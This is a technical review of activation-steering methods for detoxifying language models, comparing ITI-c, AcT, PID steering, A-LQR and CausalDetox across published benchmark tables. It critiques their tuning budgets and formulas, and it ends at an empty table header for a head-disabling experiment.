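Researchers at Apple tested ITI-c, the variant that takes its shift from a linear classifier, for reducing toxicity in Google's Gemma2-2B and Meta's Llama3-8B, two base models newer than LLaMA-7B. Applied to the attention layers of Gemma2-2B, ITI-c lowered the share of toxic continuations from 4.17% to 0.74%, a 5.6-fold reduction.

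Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, ran ITI-c as a baseline for their own method, Activation Transport (AcT). The 5.6-fold reduction was for one type of layer. Their full results show that ITI-c removed only about a quarter of the toxic continuations on another type of layer in the same model, and none on a third.

### Five ways to change an activation

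All the methods in the comparison replace a number a in a layer's output with ωa + β. They differ in how they choose the factor ω and the offset β.

ActAdd (activation addition) leaves ω at 1 and gets its offset from a single pair of prompts, one with the desired quality and one with its opposite. It subtracts one prompt's activations from the other's and multiplies the result by a strength λ. This takes almost no data, but the offset also includes the effect of every other difference between the two prompts.

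ITI-c also leaves ω at 1. It trains a linear probe to separate toxic from non-toxic sentences, then shifts activations along the probe's weight vector, which is perpendicular to its decision boundary. λ again multiplies the shift.

AurA shrinks activations instead of shifting them. For each neuron, it measures the AUROC, which is the probability that a random toxic sentence activates the neuron more than a random non-toxic one. It then sets β to zero and uses

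$$\omega = 1 - \mathrm{Gini}, \qquad \mathrm{Gini} = 2\cdot\mathrm{AUROC} - 1$$

AurA halves the activation of a neuron with an AUROC of 0.75, and sets the activation to zero for a neuron that separates the two kinds of sentence perfectly. It leaves neurons with an AUROC of 0.5 or below unchanged. It has no strength setting to tune.

The last two methods are versions of AcT. Mean-AcT shifts each activation by the difference between its non-toxic and toxic means. Linear-AcT also changes the spread, using a factor ω that it fits to the data. In both, λ blends the old value with the new one:

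$$T(a,\lambda) = (1-\lambda)\,a + \lambda\,(\omega a + \beta)$$

Rodríguez and colleagues present this λ as easier to interpret than the multipliers in ActAdd and ITI-c, since 0 means no change and 1 means the full change. For Mean-AcT, λ differs from those multipliers only in its units. With ω = 1, the formula reduces to a + λβ, the same as for ITI-c, except that λ = 1 always moves the toxic mean onto the non-toxic mean.

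The name ITI-c is also a little misleading, because this baseline uses the probe direction, while the original ITI normally used the mean difference. Rodríguez and colleagues group the mean-difference version with Mean-AcT and do not test it separately, so the original method's standard direction appears in their results as part of the new method.

AcT differs from ITI-c in a few more ways. It averages activations over all tokens of a sentence, while ITI uses the last token. It estimates its maps one layer at a time, rerunning the sentences with the earlier layers' maps applied, because changing one layer changes the input to the next. When used to remove something, such as toxicity, it changes only activations whose values fall within the range seen in the toxic training sentences.

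### The perplexity budget

Each model continued 1,000 randomly chosen RTP prompts, and the s-nlp RoBERTa classifier labelled the continuations. Rodríguez and colleagues averaged the results over five runs. They also had Llama3-8B-Instruct judge each text, counting it as toxic if "yes" scored higher than "no".

To compare methods at a similar loss of quality, the Activation Transport paper tested each method at a range of strengths. It kept the strength with the lowest toxicity rate among those that raised perplexity on 20,000 Wikipedia sentences by less than one point. It repeated this for several types of layer and reported the results for each method's best type in the main table.

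This is much fairer than running a baseline at its default strength, but the budget has weaknesses. One point is 7% of Gemma2-2B's original perplexity and 11% of Llama3-8B's, so the limit is looser for the larger model. The budget also applies only to fixed text, so the researchers separately used Mistral-7B to measure the perplexity of the continuations. They also chose strengths and layers by the same toxicity rate they reported. This makes every method with adjustable settings look slightly better than it is, and AurA has fewer such settings than the rest.

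### What the main table shows

| Model and method | Layers | Toxic (classifier) | Toxic (judge) | Perplexity, Wikipedia | Perplexity, continuations | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | – | 4.17% | 13.42% | 13.98 | 6.68 | 53.1% |
| ActAdd | MLP | 3.96% | 13.43% | 14.69 | 6.67 | 53.0% |
| AurA | MLP | 2.12% | 9.04% | 14.18 | 7.04 | 53.0% |
| ITI-c | attention | 0.74% | 5.36% | 14.90 | 7.44 | 52.6% |
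| Mean-AcT | post-normalisation | 0.54% | 4.10% | 14.21 | 7.59 | 51.6% |
| Linear-AcT | post-normalisation | 0.56% | 4.14% | 14.79 | 7.99 | 51.3% |
| Llama3-8B | – | 5.80% | 15.00% | 9.06 | 5.68 | 65.3% |
| ActAdd | attention | 5.57% | 15.73% | 9.71 | 5.85 | 65.5% |
| AurA | MLP | 1.90% | 8.12% | 9.52 | 6.05 | 65.5% |
| ITI-c | attention | 1.60% | 6.53% | 9.48 | 6.17 | 64.7% |
| Mean-AcT | attention | 1.38% | 5.60% | 9.56 | 6.36 | 64.7% |
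| Linear-AcT | attention | 1.35% | 6.68% | 9.56 | 6.28 | 64.5% |

ITI-c on attention layers is a strong baseline in this comparison. It reduces toxicity clearly more than AurA on Gemma2-2B and slightly more on Llama3-8B. ActAdd has almost no effect on either model.

The gap between ITI-c and AcT is small. On Gemma2-2B, ITI-c produces about seven toxic texts per thousand (0.74%), against five or six for Linear-AcT. This difference of 0.18 percentage points is no larger than the standard deviation between runs of either method. The gap on Gemma2-2B is clearer in the judge's ratings, at 5.36% for ITI-c against 4.14% for Linear-AcT, but on Llama3-8B ITI-c does slightly better by the same measure.

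Which method does the least damage depends on the measure. On Gemma2-2B, ITI-c raised Wikipedia perplexity by 0.92 points, just under the researchers' limit, while Mean-AcT raised it by only 0.23. But ITI-c lowered the MMLU score by half a point, and the two AcT methods lowered it by 1.5 and 1.8. The perplexity of the continuations rose by 11% with ITI-c and by 20% with Linear-AcT. If the researchers had set their limit on MMLU or on the generated text, they would have had to run AcT at a lower strength or on other layers.

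The judge flagged far more texts as toxic than the classifier did, and the proportional reductions were smaller. For ITI-c on Gemma2-2B, the judge's rate fell from 13.42% to 5.36%, a 2.5-fold reduction compared with 5.6-fold for the classifier. The absolute drop was larger, at eight percentage points compared with 3.4. ITI-c may mostly remove the open insults that the classifier recognises and leave subtler hostility, but the judge may also wrongly flag some texts whatever method is used. Rodríguez and colleagues did not have people check the texts, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations.

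### The same method on other layers

Gemma2-2B has an extra normalisation step after each attention block and each MLP block, which rescales the block's output before it joins the residual stream. Llama3-8B has no such step. The appendix gives toxicity rates for each type of layer, with the best strength for ITI-c in each case:

| Layers steered | ITI-c strength | ITI-c | Mean-AcT | Linear-AcT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
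| Gemma2-2B (4.17% unmodified), attention | 8 | 0.74% | 1.06% | 0.90% |
| Gemma2-2B, post-normalisation | 13 | 3.08% | 0.54% | 0.56% |
| Gemma2-2B, MLP | 1 | 4.50% | 1.30% | 1.30% |
| Llama3-8B (5.80% unmodified), attention | 3 | 1.60% | 1.38% | 1.35% |
| Llama3-8B, MLP | 1 | 5.62% | 2.10% | 2.23% |

ITI-c reduces toxicity when applied to attention layers, but to almost no others. On the MLP layers of Gemma2-2B, its best result within the budget was slightly higher toxicity than the unmodified model's, though the difference is within the noise. The AcT methods reduced toxicity on every type of layer.

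On Gemma2-2B's attention layers, though, ITI-c has the lowest toxicity rate of the three. AcT leads the main table because it worked on the post-normalisation layers, where ITI-c failed. The comparison on attention layers isn't quite even, since ITI-c raised Wikipedia perplexity by 0.92 points and Mean-AcT by only 0.11. With λ capped at 1, Mean-AcT could not use the rest of the allowed perplexity increase.

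The best strength for ITI-c on attention layers also differed between models: it was 8 on Gemma2-2B and 3 on Llama3-8B. Copying the value from one model to the other would have badly mistuned the baseline. The normalisation step may partly explain the difference, because it limits how much a large shift to an attention block's output can add to the residual stream. It can't fully explain it, since the same step follows the MLP blocks, where ITI-c didn't reduce toxicity.

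The search over strengths may also have been too coarse. All the strengths listed for ITI-c are whole numbers. In their truthfulness tests, Rodríguez and colleagues tried ITI-c at whole-number strengths from 1 to 15, while for ActAdd they also tried strengths below 1 in steps of 0.1. If they used the same values for toxicity, they never ran ITI-c below 1, and its best strength on MLP layers was the lowest they tried. A weaker shift might have worked better there.

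The best layer also depends on the task. On TruthfulQA, ITI-c did best on the MLP layers of both models, where it was ineffective against toxicity. At a strength of 2, it raised multiple-choice accuracy from 21.1% to 24.5% on Gemma2-2B and from 25.5% to 30.1% on Llama3-8B. Some of the higher strengths in the TruthfulQA sweeps more than halved MMLU accuracy.

AcT is less sensitive than ITI-c but still needs some tuning. On Llama3-8B's MLP layers, the best strengths were 0.9 for Mean-AcT and 0.8 for Linear-AcT, not 1, and MMLU still fell by 4.6 and 3.4 points respectively. Users also have to choose the type of layer. But Linear-AcT on attention layers at λ = 1 would have given a good result on both models without any search, and no single strength of ITI-c is known to do the same.

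### Whole layers instead of heads

Rodríguez and colleagues list "attention head search" as ITI's way of choosing where to intervene, but their own ITI-c runs appear to have worked differently.

In the Activation Transport comparison, "attention" probably means the complete output of the attention blocks, written as *a* in the notation introduced earlier, rather than the outputs *v* of chosen heads. The paper does not state this, but its description of the experiments suggests it. It reports results by type of layer, including MLP and normalisation layers, which have no heads. It describes no step that ranks heads by probe accuracy and gives no number of selected heads. Its plots show ITI-c shifting individual numbers in the output of post-normalisation layers, and the version of ITI-c adapted for image generators is also applied to whole layers.

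If it is right, the 5.6-fold reduction is evidence about shifting whole attention outputs along a probe direction, but little evidence about the value of selecting heads. In the original truthfulness tests, steering selected heads worked better than steering all of them. If that also holds for toxicity, a version of ITI with head selection and the mean-difference direction would have been a stronger baseline. ITI-c uses neither, so its results are a poor guide to how the original method would have performed.

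### Why a constant shift might fall short

Rodríguez and colleagues attribute the weaknesses of methods like ITI-c to their use of a constant shift, which can match the average activation on non-toxic text but not the spread. If toxic and non-toxic text differ in spread, some shifted activations take values that were rare in training, and later layers may process them poorly. The researchers found that the standard deviations of activations in Gemma2-2B do differ between toxic and non-toxic sentences.

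For example, an activation might have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on toxic text, and a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 on non-toxic text. A toxic sentence with a value of 2 is two standard deviations above the toxic mean. Adding 2 moves it to 4, which is four standard deviations above the non-toxic mean and so almost never occurs in non-toxic text. Halving the value before adding 2 moves it to 3, which is two standard deviations above the non-toxic mean, the same relative position it had in toxic text.

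AcT takes this idea from optimal transport, a branch of mathematics about turning one distribution into another with as little movement as possible. For single numbers, the solution is simple: sort both sets and match the smallest value with the smallest, the next with the next and so on. Linear-AcT fits a straight line through these matched pairs. Let a₁ ≤ … ≤ aₙ be the sorted toxic values and b₁ ≤ … ≤ bₙ the sorted non-toxic ones. The line minimises

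$$L(\omega,\beta) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (b_i - \omega a_i - \beta)^2$$

Setting the derivative with respect to β to zero gives β = m_b − ωm_a, where m_a and m_b are the two means. Substituting this back, and writing ã and b̃ for the values with their means subtracted, leaves

$$L(\omega) = \sum_i (\tilde b_i - \omega \tilde a_i)^2, \qquad \frac{dL}{d\omega} = -2\sum_i \tilde a_i(\tilde b_i - \omega\tilde a_i) = 0$$

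and therefore

$$\omega = \frac{\sum_i \tilde a_i \tilde b_i}{\sum_i \tilde a_i^2}$$

The denominator is the spread of the toxic values, but the 2024 version of the paper prints the spread of the non-toxic values. In the example, every b̃ is half the matching ã, so the correct formula gives ω = 0.5. The printed formula gives ω = 2, which would double the spread instead of halving it and move the value of 2 to 6. The version that Rodríguez and colleagues published in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, has the correct denominator. The toxicity rates did not change, so the mistake was evidently in the text and not in the experiment.

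The fitted slope equals r·σ_b/σ_a, where r is the correlation between the two sorted lists and σ_a and σ_b are their standard deviations. When the distributions have the same shape, r is 1, so the slope is σ_b/σ_a.

In detoxification, the toxic values are typically less spread out than the non-toxic ones, the reverse of the example. The slope is then above 1, and a constant shift leaves the activations too tightly bunched. Because a slope above 1 also pushes unusual values further away, AcT does not change values outside the observed range. When Rodríguez and colleagues removed this limit on Gemma2-2B, perplexity rose.

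### Testing the explanation

Mean-AcT, like ITI-c, shifts activations without changing their spread, while Linear-AcT also matches the spread. If mismatched spreads were what held ITI-c back, Mean-AcT should do clearly worse than Linear-AcT. But matching the spread made no measurable difference to toxicity: the rates were 0.54% for Mean-AcT and 0.56% for Linear-AcT on Gemma2-2B, and 1.38% and 1.35% on Llama3-8B. On Gemma2-2B, Mean-AcT also did slightly less damage on all three quality measures.

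However, Mean-AcT leaves some activations unshifted because of its range limit. The limit is computed from sentence averages, which vary less than the activations of single tokens, so it could exempt quite a few of those activations. Mean-AcT's protection may therefore come partly from the limit rather than the shift itself.

The paper's plots of shifted activations are weaker evidence than they seem. They show Linear-AcT matching the non-toxic distribution well and ITI-c matching it poorly, but the researchers selected the activations that were hardest to fit. The ITI-c panels also use a poor setting, applying a strength of 8 to post-normalisation layers. That strength was best for attention layers, while the best for post-normalisation layers was 13, and even then ITI-c did little to reduce toxicity.

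Two other features of AcT also explain little of its lead. Estimating the maps layer by layer lowered Mean-AcT's toxicity rate on Gemma2-2B's attention layers only from 1.12% to 1.06%, and on the post-normalisation layers from 0.62% to 0.54%. (Apple's follow-up, *LinEAS* (2025), trains the maps for all layers together.)

Averaging over tokens preserved more of the model's knowledge but removed less toxicity than using only the last token. Fitting Linear-AcT to each sentence's last token, as ITI does, reduced toxicity to 0.47%, compared with 0.70% for the average in the same experiment. It also lowered MMLU accuracy by 4.6 points, compared with 1.2 for the average.

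The choice of layer matters more than the choice between Mean-AcT and Linear-AcT. Mean-AcT's toxicity rate on Gemma2-2B ranges from 0.54% to 1.30% depending on the layers, while the difference between the two methods is never more than 0.16 points. It is still unclear why ITI-c in particular fails on post-normalisation layers. Both ITI-c and Mean-AcT apply shifts there, so the direction of the shift is an obvious possible cause. Probe directions steered much worse than mean differences in the truthfulness tests by Li and colleagues and by Sadeghi and Becker. But ITI-c did about as well as Mean-AcT on attention layers, so probe directions are not always worse for reducing toxicity.

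Matching the spread helps more on other tasks. Rodríguez and colleagues steered Gemma2-2B to write about topics such as football or clouds. Linear-AcT worked best at a strength of about 1, as the theory predicts, and a judge found the topic in 87% of its texts. Mean-AcT needed a strength of about 2.5 and ITI-c about 5. On TruthfulQA, Linear-AcT beat Mean-AcT by about one percentage point on Gemma2-2B. Linear-AcT also kept the detoxified continuations nearly as varied as the original model's. Its Self-BLEU score (lower means less overlap between texts) was 0.134, compared with 0.130 for the unmodified model, 0.140 for Mean-AcT and 0.144 for ITI-c.

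### PID steering: a baseline carried over

Other groups have since adopted Apple's setup. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025) used the same two models, classifier and quality measures to test PID steering in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*. PID steering is named after proportional-integral-derivative controllers, which can, for example, hold an oven at a set temperature.

The method treats the layers of the model as successive moments in time. At each layer k, it measures the mean difference r(k) that remains between desired and undesired text after steering the earlier layers, and computes the next shift as

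$$u(k) = K_p\, r(k) + K_i \sum_{j<k} r(j) + K_d\,\bigl(r(k) - r(k-1)\bigr)$$

A method like Mean-AcT has only the first term. Nguyen and colleagues argue that this leaves a persistent error, because each layer can introduce new differences. The sum over earlier layers strengthens the shift for as long as a difference remains, and the last term weakens it when the difference is shrinking quickly. If the differences at three successive layers are 1.0, 0.6 and 0.5, and the gains are 1, 0.1 and 0.05, Mean-AcT would shift the third layer by 0.5, while PID steering would shift it by 0.5 + 0.16 − 0.005, or about 0.66. PID steering fixes these shifts before the model generates any text, so it still adds a constant vector at each layer during generation.

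The method lowered the toxicity rate to 0.51% on Gemma2-2B and 0.72% on Llama3-8B when applied to Mean-AcT. The table lists rates of 0.74% and 1.60% for ITI-c on the same models.

These ITI-c rates match Apple's to the last digit, as do their standard deviations, the judge's rates, both perplexities and the MMLU scores. A new experiment with random sampling would not reproduce all of them, so Nguyen and colleagues almost certainly took them from Apple's paper, as they did for ActAdd and AurA. In the caption, they describe all results as averages over ten runs, but Apple ran five. The table has one new column, with ratings from a 72-billion-parameter judge, which puts ITI-c at 6.10% on Gemma2-2B. Those ratings required texts to score, so some new ITI-c output must exist, but the other figures do not seem to come from it.

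The AcT rates, by contrast, are new. Linear-AcT reached 1.00% on Gemma2-2B, compared with Apple's 0.56%, and 1.68% on Llama3-8B, compared with Apple's 1.35%. ITI-c therefore ranks ahead of Linear-AcT on both models, the reverse of Apple's ranking. But the comparison mixes numbers from two laboratories, and differences between their setups could explain a gap of this size.

PID steering's result on Gemma2-2B also exceeds Apple's limit on perplexity. It raised Wikipedia perplexity by 1.24 points, from 13.98 to 15.22, while the results it is compared with had to keep the increase below one point. Its lead on Llama3-8B is more convincing because perplexity rose by only half a point.

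### Linear optimal control: a baseline run again

Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, went further and tested models from 1 to 70 billion parameters. Their method, A-LQR, also treats layers as moments in time, but it measures the current activation while the model writes. At layer k it finds how far the activation z extends along the mean-difference direction v, compares this with a target β*, and adds

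$$u_k = (\beta_k^* - v_k^{\top} z_k)\, K_k v_k$$

If the target is 4 and the activation is at 1, the error is 3 and the push is three times K_k v_k. An activation already at 4 gets no push, whereas ITI would still shift it. The matrix K comes from the linear quadratic regulator, a standard control engineering technique that balances the remaining error against the size of the push. To compute K, the researchers approximate each layer as a linear function and work out in advance how a push will affect later layers.

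A-LQR reached toxicity rates of 0.18% on Gemma2-2B and 0.12% on Llama3-8B. For ITI, Skifstad and colleagues report 0.96% and 0.64%. They must have run the ITI baseline themselves, because their figures differ from Apple's and include five models that Apple did not test. Their main text does not state which heads or layers they steered for ITI.

The three papers can be set side by side. Each cell gives the toxicity rate on Gemma2-2B and then on Llama3-8B:

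| Method | Rodríguez and colleagues | Nguyen and colleagues | Skifstad and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 4.17%, 5.80% | 4.17%, 5.80% | 4.16%, 5.14% |
| ActAdd | 3.96%, 5.57% | 3.96%, 5.57% | 1.10%, 0.56% |
| ITI-c or ITI | 0.74%, 1.60% | 0.74%, 1.60% | 0.96%, 0.64% |
| Mean-AcT | 0.54%, 1.38% | 0.68%, 1.21% | 0.50%, 0.72% |
| Linear-AcT | 0.56%, 1.35% | 1.00%, 1.68% | 0.92%, 1.04% |
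| PID steering | – | 0.51%, 0.72% | 0.86%, 0.70% |
| A-LQR | – | – | 0.18%, 0.12% |

ActAdd's results depend heavily on the quality limit. Under Apple's limit, it had almost no effect on Llama3-8B, with a toxicity rate of 5.57%. In the newest paper, it reached 0.56% on the same model and beat every method except A-LQR, but MMLU accuracy fell from 66% to 48%.

ITI reduced toxicity on Llama3-8B eightfold, compared with 3.6-fold in Apple's test, but MMLU accuracy fell by 3.9 points instead of 0.6, and the perplexity of the continuations rose by 39% instead of 9%. On Gemma2-2B, ITI did worse than Apple's ITI-c on both toxicity and MMLU, so a higher intervention strength can't be the only difference between the two experiments. Text from the unmodified Gemma2-2B had a perplexity of 8.95 under Mistral-7B, compared with 6.68 in Apple's experiment, which suggests that the two groups sampled or scored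 the text differently.

Skifstad and colleagues dropped the one-point Wikipedia budget. Their two descriptions of how they tuned the methods are inconsistent. In the text, they tune every method for low toxicity and varied wording, and treat perplexity and MMLU as "blind" checks not used in the choice. In the caption of the results table, they instead describe the largest reduction in toxicity that keeps perplexity "within an acceptable margin" of the original, without giving the margin. One controller in the appendix raised perplexity on Qwen2.5-3B from 9 to 376, so any limit they applied excluded little. A-LQR itself raised perplexity on that model to 22.

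Across the seven models tested with ITI, its reduction in toxicity ranged from eightfold on Llama3-8B to 2.3-fold on Qwen2.5-32B, where the rate fell from 3.72% to 1.62%. Its ranking against other methods varied by model. On Llama3-8B, ITI had a lower toxicity rate than Mean-AcT, Linear-AcT and PID steering, but the highest perplexity of the four. On Gemma2-2B, it had the highest toxicity rate of the four.

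Results from the wider range of models also give some support to Apple's argument for matching the spread. Mean-AcT does as well as Linear-AcT or better on Gemma2-2B and Llama3-8B in all three papers, within the noise, but its results on other models were erratic. On Qwen2.5-14B it left toxicity slightly above the original 3.26%, at 3.64%, while Linear-AcT lowered it to 0.78%. On Qwen2.5-3B it lowered toxicity to 0.04%, but the perplexity of the continuations rose from 9 to 23, compared with 10 for Linear-AcT. Linear-AcT did poorly on the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, lowering toxicity only from 4.40% to 3.10%. ITI lowered it to 0.56% on that model but raised perplexity from 8.9 to 11.7.

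## Choosing heads by cause instead of probe accuracy: CausalDetox

Apple's experiments give little evidence about ITI's choice of heads, because ITI-c probably shifted the whole output of the attention blocks. In *CausalDetox*, Wang, Chen and colleagues tested how well the original head-by-head method reduces toxicity, using four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three datasets. It lowered the average toxicity score by 5% to 41%.

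CausalDetox compares standard inference-time intervention (ITI) with a variant that applies the same kind of shift but picks heads by an estimate of how much each one causes toxicity, instead of by probe accuracy. The variant had a lower toxicity score than standard ITI in all twelve comparisons, mostly by small margins.

### Why a readable head may do nothing

Probe accuracy does not measure how the model uses a head's output. Suppose a head outputs two numbers, and the first is 1 for toxic text and 0 for harmless text. A probe on this head would always be right. But if the matrix W_O multiplies the first number by zero, that number has no effect on what the head adds to the residual stream. ITI would rank this head at the top and shift its first number, but the model's text would not change.

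Milder cases are more plausible. A head may write in a direction that later layers hardly use, or carry information that several other heads also carry, so changing it alone has little effect. Probes can also miss heads that matter. For example, a probe on a head that promotes insults in only a few contexts would classify most sentences poorly.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Wang and colleagues rank heads by the probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS), a measure from the theory of causation. Treat a head as a switch Z that is either on or off, and let Y be the outcome, toxic or harmless. Y(on) is the outcome if someone sets the switch to on, and Y(off) the outcome if someone sets it to off. Then

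$$\mathrm{PN} = P\big(Y(\text{off}) = \text{harmless} \mid Z=\text{on},\, Y=\text{toxic}\big)$$

$$\mathrm{PS} = P\big(Y(\text{on}) = \text{toxic} \mid Z=\text{off},\, Y=\text{harmless}\big)$$

$$\mathrm{PNS} = P\big(Y(\text{on}) = \text{toxic},\; Y(\text{off}) = \text{harmless}\big)$$

PN, the probability of necessity, is the chance that switching the head off would have prevented a toxic text. PS, the probability of sufficiency, is the chance that switching it on would have made a harmless text toxic. PNS, the probability of necessity and sufficiency, is the share of all cases in which the text would be toxic with the head on and harmless with it off.

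Suppose that, out of 100 prompts, 30 give toxic text only when the head is on, 20 give toxic text either way, and 50 give harmless text either way. PNS is then 30%. If the head is on for half of each group, 25 prompts give toxic text with the head on, and switching it off would have prevented 15 of those toxic texts, so PN is 60%. Another 40 prompts give harmless text with the head off, and switching it on would have made 15 of those texts toxic, so PS is 37.5%.

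A researcher can measure a head's effect by running the same prompt twice, once with the head intact and once with it disabled. In medicine, nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a drug. Wang and colleagues call it infeasible to observe both outcomes in a language model too, but the only obstacle there is computing time. Testing all 1,024 heads of a typical 7B model on 100 prompts would take about 102,000 generations. At the 1.35 seconds per input that they measured for LLaMA-3-8B, that is roughly 38 hours on one GPU.

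### How the score is estimated

Wang and colleagues instead calculate a score from labelled sentences, without disabling anything. They record every head's output on each sentence, then use a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses data, to reduce these outputs to 32 numbers per sentence, written c. These numbers are meant to capture confounders, features such as topic or style that affect both the heads and the label. For each head, a linear model then predicts the toxicity label from the head's output z and c, with weights β on z, weights γ on c, and noise variance η².

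Let s be the part of the prediction that comes from the head and g the part that comes from c, both measured from their averages. The score is

$$S = \frac{1}{2\eta^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(s_i^2 + 2 s_i g_i\right) = \frac{1}{2\eta^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left((s_i+g_i)^2 - g_i^2\right)$$

The second form follows from completing the square. It measures how much the predicted label varies with the head and the confounders together, minus the variation due to the confounders alone.

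If there are no confounders, g is zero, and the score becomes

$$S = \frac{n}{2}\cdot\frac{R^2}{1-R^2}$$

where R² is the share of the label's variance that the head predicts. Ranking heads by S would then be the same as ranking them by how well a linear probe fits. Apart from using a different measure of fit, the causal criterion therefore differs from a probe only in its correction for c.

That correction depends on a strong assumption about what c captures. If toxic sentences in the data are more often about immigration and c doesn't capture the topic, a head that only detects the topic will appear to cause toxicity. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this risk. Because toxicity itself affects many heads, c may also capture toxicity, and the correction would then remove some of the effect they want to measure.

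Another problem is that the label describes a sentence the model read, so changing a head cannot change the label. The score therefore measures how heads respond to toxic input, while the aim is to find heads that produce toxic output. The paper describes S as a lower bound on the logarithm of PNS, but S is positive whenever g is zero, and the logarithm of a probability is never positive, so S can rank heads but not estimate a probability. Wang and colleagues do not claim full causal identification, and they support the ranking with separate experiments that disable heads.

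Selection is also fast. The reported times are 6 seconds for the causal score and 27 for probes, a 4.5-fold speed-up, although CausalDetox claims a sevenfold one. Both times are negligible compared with the hour of GPU time needed to record the activations.

### ParaTox and the shift

ParaDetox contains matched pairs of toxic and harmless sentences, but ToxiGen and Implicit Hate do not. Wang and colleagues therefore had Vicuna-13B write a toxic and a harmless paraphrase of each sentence in those two datasets, and called the result ParaTox. They chose Vicuna because the LLaMA models they tried often refused. Vicuna produced a usable toxic version for 88.4% of the ToxiGen sentences and 99.6% of those from Implicit Hate. In their results, "ToxiGen" and "Implicit Hate" refer to these paraphrases, not the original datasets.

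For a constant shift, it doesn't matter which toxic sentence is paired with which neutral one, because the average of the differences within pairs always equals the difference between the two averages. Pairing helps because the toxic and neutral sets then cover the same topics. A toxic paraphrase of a neutral remark must add hostility that the original lacked, so the two versions can't have quite the same meaning.

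The paper's formula for the shift has the wrong sign under the main text's definitions. It subtracts the activations for x⁺ from those for x⁻, the toxic paraphrase, so adding the result would push the model towards toxicity. The appendix swaps the two definitions, which gives the right sign. Since toxicity fell, the mistake is almost certainly only in the text.

The second problem affects the strength of the intervention. The original ITI scales the direction to length 1, so it shifts a head by α·σ, while the printed formula uses the full mean difference, of length D, so it shifts the head by α·σ·D. With σ = 0.5 and α = 5, the original ITI shifts every head by 2.5, but the printed formula shifts a head with D = 1.4 by 3.5 and a head with D = 0.2 by only 0.5. Wang and colleagues adapted the original ITI code with few changes, so their experiments may have used directions of length 1. Until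 that is clear, their α = 5 is not comparable with the α = 15 of the truthfulness tests.

### Standard ITI and the causal variant

Each model continued toxic sentences, and Detoxify scored the continuations. GPT-4o-mini rated their fluency as 0 for gibberish, 1 for awkward or unclear text and 2 for fluent text. Wang and colleagues chose heads and directions using half of the pairs and tested on the other half, then swapped the halves and averaged the results.

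| Dataset and model | No intervention | ITI | Causal variant | Cut by ITI | Fluency: none, ITI, causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen, LLaMA-3-8B | 0.2499 | 0.2081 | 0.1829 | 17% | 1.50, 1.49, 1.74 |
| ToxiGen, Vicuna-7B | 0.1778 | 0.1640 | 0.1391 | 8% | 1.59, 1.28, 1.37 |
| ToxiGen, Mistral-7B | 0.1591 | 0.1331 | 0.1212 | 16% | 1.65, 1.04, 1.49 |
| ToxiGen, Qwen-7B | 0.2555 | 0.1731 | 0.1524 | 32% | 1.58, 1.14, 1.38 |
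| Implicit Hate, LLaMA-3-8B | 0.2985 | 0.2360 | 0.2142 | 21% | 1.40, 1.28, 1.28 |
| Implicit Hate, Vicuna-7B | 0.2278 | 0.1950 | 0.1547 | 14% | 1.55, 1.50, 1.60 |
| Implicit Hate, Mistral-7B | 0.2361 | 0.2171 | 0.1936 | 8% | 1.62, 1.35, 1.59 |
| Implicit Hate, Qwen-7B | 0.2833 | 0.1671 | 0.1446 | 41% | 1.90, 1.91, 1.91 |
| ParaDetox, LLaMA-3-8B | 0.4751 | 0.3785 | 0.3640 | 20% | 1.47, 1.25, 1.37 |
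| ParaDetox, Vicuna-7B | 0.3865 | 0.3580 | 0.3475 | 7% | 1.78, 1.74, 1.78 |
| ParaDetox, Mistral-7B | 0.3102 | 0.2826 | 0.2477 | 9% | 1.83, 1.72, 1.70 |
| ParaDetox, Qwen-7B | 0.4559 | 0.4345 | 0.3811 | 5% | 1.97, 1.95, 1.97 |

On average, ITI cut the score by 17% and the causal variant cut it by 26%. ITI's smallest and largest cuts were both on Qwen-7B, with the same number of heads and the same strength, so the dataset alone can change the size of the cut eightfold.

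The "up to 5.34% greater toxicity reduction" in the abstract is the absolute gap of 0.0534 between the two methods for Qwen-7B on ParaDetox, the largest of the twelve gaps. This is a 12% reduction relative to ITI's score. The average gap is 0.025.

Fluency supports the causal variant more clearly than the size of these gaps does. The causal variant's text was more fluent than ITI's in nine comparisons and less fluent in one, so it did not reach lower toxicity simply by damaging the text more.

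### Tuning, error ranges and human ratings

Wang and colleagues list one setting per model, apparently for both methods: 36 heads for LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen-7B, 18 for Vicuna-7B and 5 for Mistral-7B, always with α = 5. They report testing other settings only for the causal variant, not for ITI. The two methods also pick different heads, so the same α can disturb the model by different amounts. On ToxiGen, ITI raised LLaMA-3-8B's perplexity from 13.0 to 19.4, while the causal variant left it unchanged. ITI might have done better there with a lower α or fewer heads.

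The gap of 0.0534 depends heavily on this choice. On ParaDetox, the causal variant scored 0.3811 for Qwen-7B at the chosen setting, the lowest of six. The other five scores ranged from 0.3816 to 0.4394, and the highest exceeds ITI's 0.4345. For Mistral-7B, four of the five alternative settings gave the causal variant a higher score than ITI's 0.2826, and the fifth produced mostly gibberish. The researchers ran these searches on the same benchmarks they used for the main comparison, which favours the method they tuned.

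The error ranges of ITI and the causal variant overlap in eight of the twelve comparisons, and those of ITI and the unmodified model overlap in seven. Overlap does not rule out a real difference. The causal variant leads in every row, which would be unlikely if the methods were equally good and equally well tuned, but they may not have been equally well tuned.

Two of the researchers also rated continuations of 60 prompts by LLaMA-3-8B without knowing which method had produced them. The average toxicity was 0.240 for the unmodified model, 0.203 for ITI and 0.184 for the causal variant. ITI differs from the causal variant by about one output in 60 and from the unmodified model by about two. The raters disagreed on 13% of the outputs, or about eight in 60, so the study is too small to rank the methods.

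If two people each label 60 texts 0 or 1, the average must be a multiple of 1/120, such as 0.183 or 0.242. None of the three reported averages is, so some ratings may be missing.

### Disabling the heads

Better evidence for the causal ranking comes from an experiment without any shift. Wang and colleagues disabled the top-ranked heads of LLaMA-3-8B and measured toxicity on ToxiGen, where the intact model scores 0.2499:

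| Heads disabled | Toxicity, causal ranking | Toxicity, probe ranking | Perplexity, causal ranking | Perplexity, probe ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
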